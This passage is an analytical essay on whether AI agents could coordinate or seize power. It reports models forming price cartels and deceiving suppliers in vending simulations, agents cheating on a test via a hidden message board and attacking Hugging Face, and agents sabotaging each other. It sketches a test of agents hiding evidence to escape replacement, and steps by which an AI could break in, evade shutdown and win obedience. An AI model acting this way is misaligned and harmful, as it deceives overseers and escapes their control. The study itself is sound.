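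A later cartel was less stable. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email one another under pseudonyms. Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks, which cost them all $1.50 a bottle, for less than $2.15 (Reece, 2026). When the others agreed, Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

Suppose the three machines would sell 300 bottles between them. If they shared the customers equally at $2.15, each would make 100 × $0.65 = $65. If one machine charged a cent less and every customer switched to it, its owner would make 300 × $0.64 = $192, so the temptation to undercut was strong. Sol could break its promise without penalty because nobody could enforce it. AIs dividing up the world would face the same problem.

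Results since then have been mixed. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported in May that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than earlier models. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to start price collusion in the arena, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. But in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), three newer models played four arena games in September without colluding. Four games is a small sample, and all three models deceived their suppliers, so greater honesty doesn't explain the result.

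Training probably explains much of this variation. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, reports that Anthropic blamed Claude's lying and cartels partly on training for business tasks and partly on training to resist hostile agents. Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8. Anderson writes that the behaviour then disappeared, although Andon Labs still found some cartels. If training can produce cartels by accident, developers can probably train models to form fewer of them.

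These cartels did not clearly go against the owners' wishes, since each model's instructions were to make money and high prices did that. A real owner might object to breaking competition law, or might privately approve. The closest any model came to seeking power was Fable 5's plan to make a competitor depend on it for supplies and then dictate that competitor's prices. Even that plan served a simulated business that would end after a year.

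### Agents that found one another

Agents have also coordinated with each other outside experiments designed to study coordination. In September 2026, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* reported that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had used a public wiki as a shared message board while working on web-search tasks, writing about 18,000 posts.

Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes a separate group of OpenAI agents that took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They shared a hidden message board, called themselves a "swarm" and used one another's discoveries. One agent reasoned that it should continue partly because its peers were doing so. OpenAI cleared the first message board without realising what it was, and the agents eventually rebuilt it.

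This is more deliberate than copying a teammate's code, but the agents were only trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. Anderson notes that they seem to have looked for other agents mainly after getting stuck, and to have kept to that goal throughout.

No agent is known to have reported the others or tried to stop them. But the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so they may not have been typical. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for these tests and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks.

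OpenAI believes its training contributed to the incident. It had trained models to work as subagents, which carry out parts of a larger job for a coordinating agent, and this may have taught them to defer to other agents. If so, the training made it easier for the agents to form a group, even though nobody had told them to. Anderson adds that Claude agents also coordinated without permission during tests by AISI, so the problem isn't confined to one developer.

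Anderson worries that future groups of AI agents will have larger aims. An agent with an ambitious goal has more reason to recruit others than one with a modest goal, which it can often achieve alone, so over time the groups that form would tend to have ambitious goals. This is plausible, but Anderson admits that the Hugging Face incident gives mixed evidence for it. An ambitious recruiter also has to persuade agents that have their own work to do, and the more it asks of them, the more of them may refuse.

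Agents with the same developer can also fight each other. Anthropic put Claude agents in one shared codebase and told each to convert it to a different programming language. The agents tried to shut each other down, and some escalated to sabotage. This supports Barnett's point that copies of a model need not be on the same side. Hammond and colleagues treat conflict as a separate danger from collusion and from miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal still get in each other's way.

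### Four kinds of coordination

"Coordination" covers very different behaviour in these cases. In imitation, one agent copies another. In a convention, agents make the same choice because the others are making it. In profitable collusion, several agents benefit from an arrangement at someone else's expense. In deliberate joint planning, agents share information or divide up work to reach a common end.

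| Kind | Clearest example | Same model? | Same owner? | Same task? | Lasting power sought? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Vaid's coding teams | Yes, in most experiments | Yes | Yes | No |
| Convention | De Marzo and colleagues' groups | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Profitable collusion | The February vending cartel | No, three developers | No, rival simulated businesses | Similar tasks, but in competition | No, profit over one year |
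| Joint planning | The Hugging Face attack | Same developer | Yes | Similar tests | No, test answers |

Researchers have seen all four, but the first two are much better documented. Joint planning without permission is rarer, and the known cases involved agents from a single company. The 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem planned on a far larger scale, but humans had set them to work on it.

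None of these agents planned together to gain lasting power, and most had the same developer. Those are fair grounds for scepticism, but imitation could still matter in a takeover that somebody else began. In Christiano's story of a cascade of failures, each AI only has to respond to a crisis in the same way as the others, and Vaid's agents behaved alike after seeing just one cheat accepted.

Small differences between agents can determine how far such a cascade goes. Suppose there are 100 agents, and each will break a rule once it has seen enough others do so. The first needs no example, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on. The first agent breaks the rule, the second follows, and eventually all 100 do. If the second agent needs two examples instead of one, the first breaks the rule and nobody follows. The two groups differ only in that one agent's threshold, so a survey of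 their average willingness to cheat would barely distinguish them.

### Whether capability brings cooperation

Greater capability may not make AIs better at cooperating. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that it won't if developers keep building AI in the usual way. The paper calls this approach solipsistic because it treats the world as something that doesn't react. Developers train a model with fixed data and fixed tests, but the people, institutions and other AIs it deals with after release change their behaviour in response to it.

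In one imagined scenario, three rival booking systems in San Francisco in 2027 each make phantom reservations so that their own users will be sure of a table. Restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking, and pricing programs raise prices because demand seems high. Every system does its job well, yet the evening ends with empty tables in fully booked restaurants and hundreds of people unable to eat.

Trivedi and colleagues call this kind of success self-undermining. The harder a system exploits a pattern in other people's behaviour, the more reason those people have to change their behaviour. A more capable system would find more patterns and exploit them harder, so greater capability could make the problem worse.

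This seems to support premise 4, that independent systems won't cooperate to seize power, but the support is weaker than the title suggests. Trivedi and colleagues define cooperation as the process by which a society settles on arrangements that benefit it and avoids harmful ones. A price cartel wouldn't count, even if its members coordinated perfectly. Trivedi and colleagues themselves mention pricing programs that learned to keep prices high without communicating. AIs could therefore be bad at cooperating in this sense and still be good at colluding against us.

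The argument also depends on how developers train their models, and their methods are changing. Companies want large teams of agents to do large tasks, so Anderson expects them to train agents together more often and in more complex ways. This might teach agents to deal with how others react, as Trivedi and colleagues want, but it might also teach them to form the sort of group that attacked Hugging Face.

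The evidence on whether more capable models coordinate more is mixed. More capable models could agree in larger groups when the choice was meaningless. But Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) suggests that agents can struggle to do practical work together. And Claude Opus 5.5 neither copied cheats in Vaid's experiments nor colluded in the September arena games, though it was newer than several models that did one or the other. The ability to coordinate may grow with capability, while the willingness to misuse it depends more on training. That would reassure people who trust the training much more than those who think a capable model could hide what it had learned.

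### Rival agents against both owners

The most informative test would be whether agents from rival developers coordinate against their owners' wishes. The agents in the February vending cartel came from three rival developers, but they weren't acting against their owners' wishes, since every owner stood to profit.

Researchers could test whether agents coordinate when doing so harms their owners. Suppose two rival firms each use an agent from a different developer to manage their suppliers, and each firm plans to replace its agent with a cheaper one at the end of the month. Each agent could help the other avoid replacement by hiding evidence that the other's firm needs to make the switch. Both firms have forbidden private arrangements between the agents and would lose money if the agents made one. The agents can write to each other about ordinary business, but nobody suggests that they help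 each other.

If the agents struck a deal, the researchers could investigate why by repeating the test with two copies of one model, to see how much a shared origin matters, and again with no replacement planned. If the agents made private arrangements just as often when they had nothing to gain, they would probably be making mistakes or following a habit of being helpful. Deals that appeared only when both agents faced replacement would be much more worrying, especially if the agents hid the deals and kept their promises even when they would have benefited from breaking them.

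One such deal would show that having separate owners and developers doesn't always stop AIs from coordinating, but a sceptic could still regard it as a rare accident. If such deals happened regularly, the structural version of the argument would lose much of its support, because it relies on rival systems to block one another. If capable agents kept refusing these deals, even with a lot to gain and no sign that anyone was watching, premise 4 would have better evidence than it has now. Researchers would need to repeat the test with each generation of models, since cartels in Vending-Bench came and went within months.

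## Whether one system could reach across many domains

One AI system wouldn't need rival agents to cooperate if it could take over their domains itself. The difficulty would depend partly on how separate the domains are. A power company, a bank and a hospital have different owners and do different work, but all three may use the same operating system, the same security product and the same few providers of computing services.

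### Shared software

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update that crashed Windows computers around the world. The crashes grounded flights, knocked out some financial companies and news outlets, and disrupted hospitals, small businesses and government offices, as Ortutay (2026) recalls in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*. Microsoft estimated that the update affected about 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of those running Windows.

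Shared software can make an attack on many domains much easier, just as similarity among AIs can help a plot. An attacker with an independent 10% chance of getting into each of ten domains would get into all ten once in ten billion attempts. If all ten rely on one product, and a flaw in that product is enough to get into every domain, the chance is 10%.

But the CrowdStrike outage is evidence that one mistake can disable many organisations, not that one attacker could control them, because nobody can control a crashed computer. CrowdStrike also had its customers' permission to update their machines, whereas an attacker would have to steal that access. The company withdrew the update in under 80 minutes, but staff then spent days repairing computers by hand.

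AI agents may already have tried to spread through shared software. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) describes a Reuters report that in May 2026 OpenAI agents targeted RubyGems, a site where programmers get ready-made code. Researchers linked the agents to hundreds of malicious packages there. RubyGems had not confirmed the link, according to the Chinese outlet 字母榜 (2026) in *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？*.

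### Amodei's warning

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for the industry to slow down (Amodei, 2026). He worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet "with a persistent botnet", perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A botnet is a large group of devices that an attacker has infected and controls remotely.

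Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. Franzen reports that METR counted about 1,200 agents sending more than 70,000 messages and files through their hidden message board, and roughly 700 agents joining the attack. Some risked their own test scores to run experiments whose results might help the group.

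Amodei argued that a swarm with the same faults and greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe, and that those abilities were coming soon. The faults are well documented. The evidence that AI is speeding up its own development is more mixed, since METR found a large effect at Anthropic, while Google DeepMind found no significant effect in its own research. Extending the argument from there to the whole internet is Amodei's own judgment, and he gives no calculation for it in the essay.

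The essay also describes what a swarm might become able to do, which is different from predicting that one will do it. The forecast window runs from March to September 2027, so the internet's survival to December 2026 is not evidence for or against the forecast. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, agreed within hours that the industry needed to slow down, but his statement, as Franzen quotes it, did not endorse the forecast.

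Several security experts thought the forecast was wrong. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, quotes Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify, who considers taking over the entire internet nearly impossible, and expensive even for AI agents. The internet runs on many different networks and technologies, so a single takeover of them all is hard to imagine. Greg Notch of the security company Expel called the idea "far-fetched" and complained that people who make such claims don't show how it would happen. Sabin adds that OpenAI had turned off the Hugging Face attackers' safety classifiers.

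Others in the industry held views closer to Amodei's. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel said that swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage, and that they would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. Jack Nelson of Ivanti thought thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions at machine speed could be very disruptive.

Dhamani and Madduluri could both be right. The CrowdStrike update affected less than 1% of Windows computers but still grounded planes. "The entire internet" is a much larger target than an attacker needs to do great harm, and probably larger than an AI would need to seize power. As Dhamani pointed out, it would be more useful to ask what "take over" means in practice.

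Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, made a different objection. "AI agents did exactly what they were trained to do," Misra told Ortutay, adding that the security around the tests was extremely lax. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the agents had developed their own agenda, since they were only trying to get the answers to a test. It is less reassuring about the damage such agents could do. Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face, and an agent seeking a high score could still cause a bank to lose its records.

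Misra's view offers some hope because lax security is easier to fix than a hostile AI. But the problem extended beyond OpenAI. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means.

### Four steps to ruling

Taking over the internet would still not be the same as ruling the world. An AI that tried to rule by hacking would have to break into the systems it needed, keep its access, operate what it had seized and get people to obey it. Its overall chance is

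P(rule) = P(break in) × P(keep access) × P(operate) × P(obeyed),

where each probability assumes that the AI has managed the steps before it.

Suppose the four chances are 90%, 50%, 30% and 10%. The AI then succeeds about 1.4% of the time. Making the break-in certain would raise that only to 1.5%, but doubling all three of the other chances would raise it to about 11%. These invented numbers illustrate why even dramatic news about hacking may be weak evidence about the risk of takeover if the later steps are much harder. A more capable model might also improve at all four steps together, and its overall chance of success could then rise quickly.

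### Breaking in

The best evidence about the first step comes from a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Earlier AISI tests included a weak path for models to find, but nobody deliberately planted one in this network.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models compromised Zero Energy, a UK cyber test, without human help in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports 11 such runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

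AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Claude Mythos Preview had only in April become the first model to finish a much easier test, on a small and weakly defended network. AISI reported then that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

Zorz (2026) lists important limits to this result in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection, but no people or AI systems were watching for intruders or responding to them. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The network was small, with no real users or cloud services, and the models had only one narrow goal.

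The lack of active defenders probably matters most. Fifteen hours is long enough for an alert security team to notice an intruder and cut it off, though many companies have nobody on duty overnight to do that. Other limits may have made the test harder for the models. AISI noted that they might do better with larger budgets, better supporting software or a human to guide them.

Results on real products are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63% of easy challenges involving real software and hardware, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded on 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved a challenge in the top "Elite" category. A system that had to break into every important network would presumably face some Elite-level defences.

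Outside the laboratory, attackers have been slower to benefit. In September, Martin reported that software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in attacks that used AI. None of the weaknesses involved were new, and the NCSC blamed people who used AI tools, not AIs acting for themselves.

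AI quickly became able to break into at least some well-built networks. But nobody has shown that one system could break into thousands of different, actively defended networks at once, which is closer to what a takeover would require.

### Keeping access

Criminals have controlled large numbers of devices without AI. In March 2026, American, German and Canadian authorities acted together against four botnets that had infected more than 3 million devices, according to 字母榜. Most of the devices were cameras, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers, which can keep working normally for their owners while an attacker controls them.

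Owners can overlook an infection for a long time. But 3 million infected devices are well under 1% of the billions on the internet, and the authorities still found the infected networks. Controlling a camera is also much less useful than controlling a bank's payment system, where staff check the records every day and can restore them from copies.

An AI botnet might be easier to stop than an ordinary one. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told Sabin that hijacked devices cost an attacker little to run, while an AI swarm needs models and computing power. He said this gives defenders a kind of control they have never had over a botnet. A company that sells access to its model can watch for attacks and cut the attacker off. An attacker who uses an open-weight model avoids this but still has to pay for computers.

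The need to run a model limits how many systems an AI could take over, but that limit may be quite high. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, the $15 million that OpenAI put on its Navier–Stokes effort would pay for about 89,000 attempts on networks like Zero Energy. Real networks might cost more to attack, but a government or a large company could afford that, and agents inside an AI company might use its computers without paying. Anthropic has also seen attackers switch to open models after running into Claude's safeguards. Once an AI had broken into a device, it might leave ordinary malicious software there, so it wouldn't have to keep a model running for every camera it controlled.

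Lee's point applies more strongly to the AI itself. A swarm that runs in one company's data centres can lose everything when the company switches them off, even if it has infected millions of devices elsewhere. To survive, it would need to run on other sufficiently powerful computers without their owners noticing.

Zero Energy didn't test whether the models could hold the network against people trying to take it back, because they were finished once they reached their goal. The agents that used a public wiki as a message board wrote thousands of posts before outsiders exposed them, but nobody was guarding the wiki the way a bank guards its accounts.

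### Operating what was seized

Wrecking a power station takes much less control than running one, because an attacker who wants a blackout only has to make something stop. An AI that wanted to rule would need to keep the electricity on, at least to power its own computers.

The closest evidence comes from another AISI simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial control system. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and that no earlier model had done so. This shows that a model can sometimes carry an attack through to industrial equipment, at least in a simulation, but not that it could keep a real plant working through a heatwave, a broken pump and a late fuel delivery.

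Capable models could probably learn much of what a power plant's engineers know. They can read manuals and sensor data, and some already do difficult paid work. But they can't replace a fallen power line or carry a spare part up a ladder. Until robots can do those jobs reliably, an AI that seized a power grid would still need repair crews to come to work.

Using stolen control also makes it easier to lose. A hijacked router that does nothing unusual attracts little attention, but if a substation starts cutting power to streets, engineers will soon look for the cause. An AI could avoid suspicion by making only small changes, but that would limit what it gained. It could instead use all of its control at once, before people could respond, which would cause chaos but would be a poor way to run an economy.

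Most official warnings concern that kind of damage. NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Ortutay mentions possible attacks on electrical grids, water, transport and financial institutions. Such attacks would be disasters and could kill many people, but an attacker might carry them out without being able to operate the systems it damaged.

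### Ruling people

Ransomware gangs have some experience with the first three steps. They break into a hospital's computers, lock the files and demand money. Hospitals sometimes pay, but the gang doesn't then run the hospital. Doctors go back to paper records, managers call the police, and the gang doesn't decide who gets an operation.

An AI that controlled a whole country's electricity and payment systems could make a much larger threat. Some governments might give in, especially if disconnecting the affected systems would kill more people than obeying. But they would also have to believe that the AI would hold back once they obeyed, which is the same problem of broken promises that Fearon described. If people expected it to demand more every month, they would have a strong reason to accept the damage now and rebuild without it.

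Deception might work better than threats. A lorry driver who gets each day's route from an app doesn't usually know whether a person or a program chose it. If an AI took over the app, the driver would probably keep following its routes. Many people could serve an AI without agreeing to, as long as the instructions looked normal. But a takeover eventually requires abnormal instructions, such as to arrest a minister or send a city's food somewhere else, and then people would ask who gave them.

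An AI might also get people to obey it without hacking anyone. In a 1951 speech quoted in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, Alan Turing suggested that intelligent machines could one day "take control" because they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". A sufficiently persuasive AI might win followers, advise presidents or give such good advice that people stopped questioning it. Tests like Zero Energy include no people to persuade or frighten, so they provide no evidence about whether an AI could gain obedience this way.

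For now, an AI would have to win most of that obedience from scratch, because people have formally put AI in charge of very little. That could change even if AI got no better at hacking. If a hospital's staff had spent ten years taking their rotas, budgets and drug orders from an AI, another system that took control of that AI would also gain the staff's habit of following its instructions.
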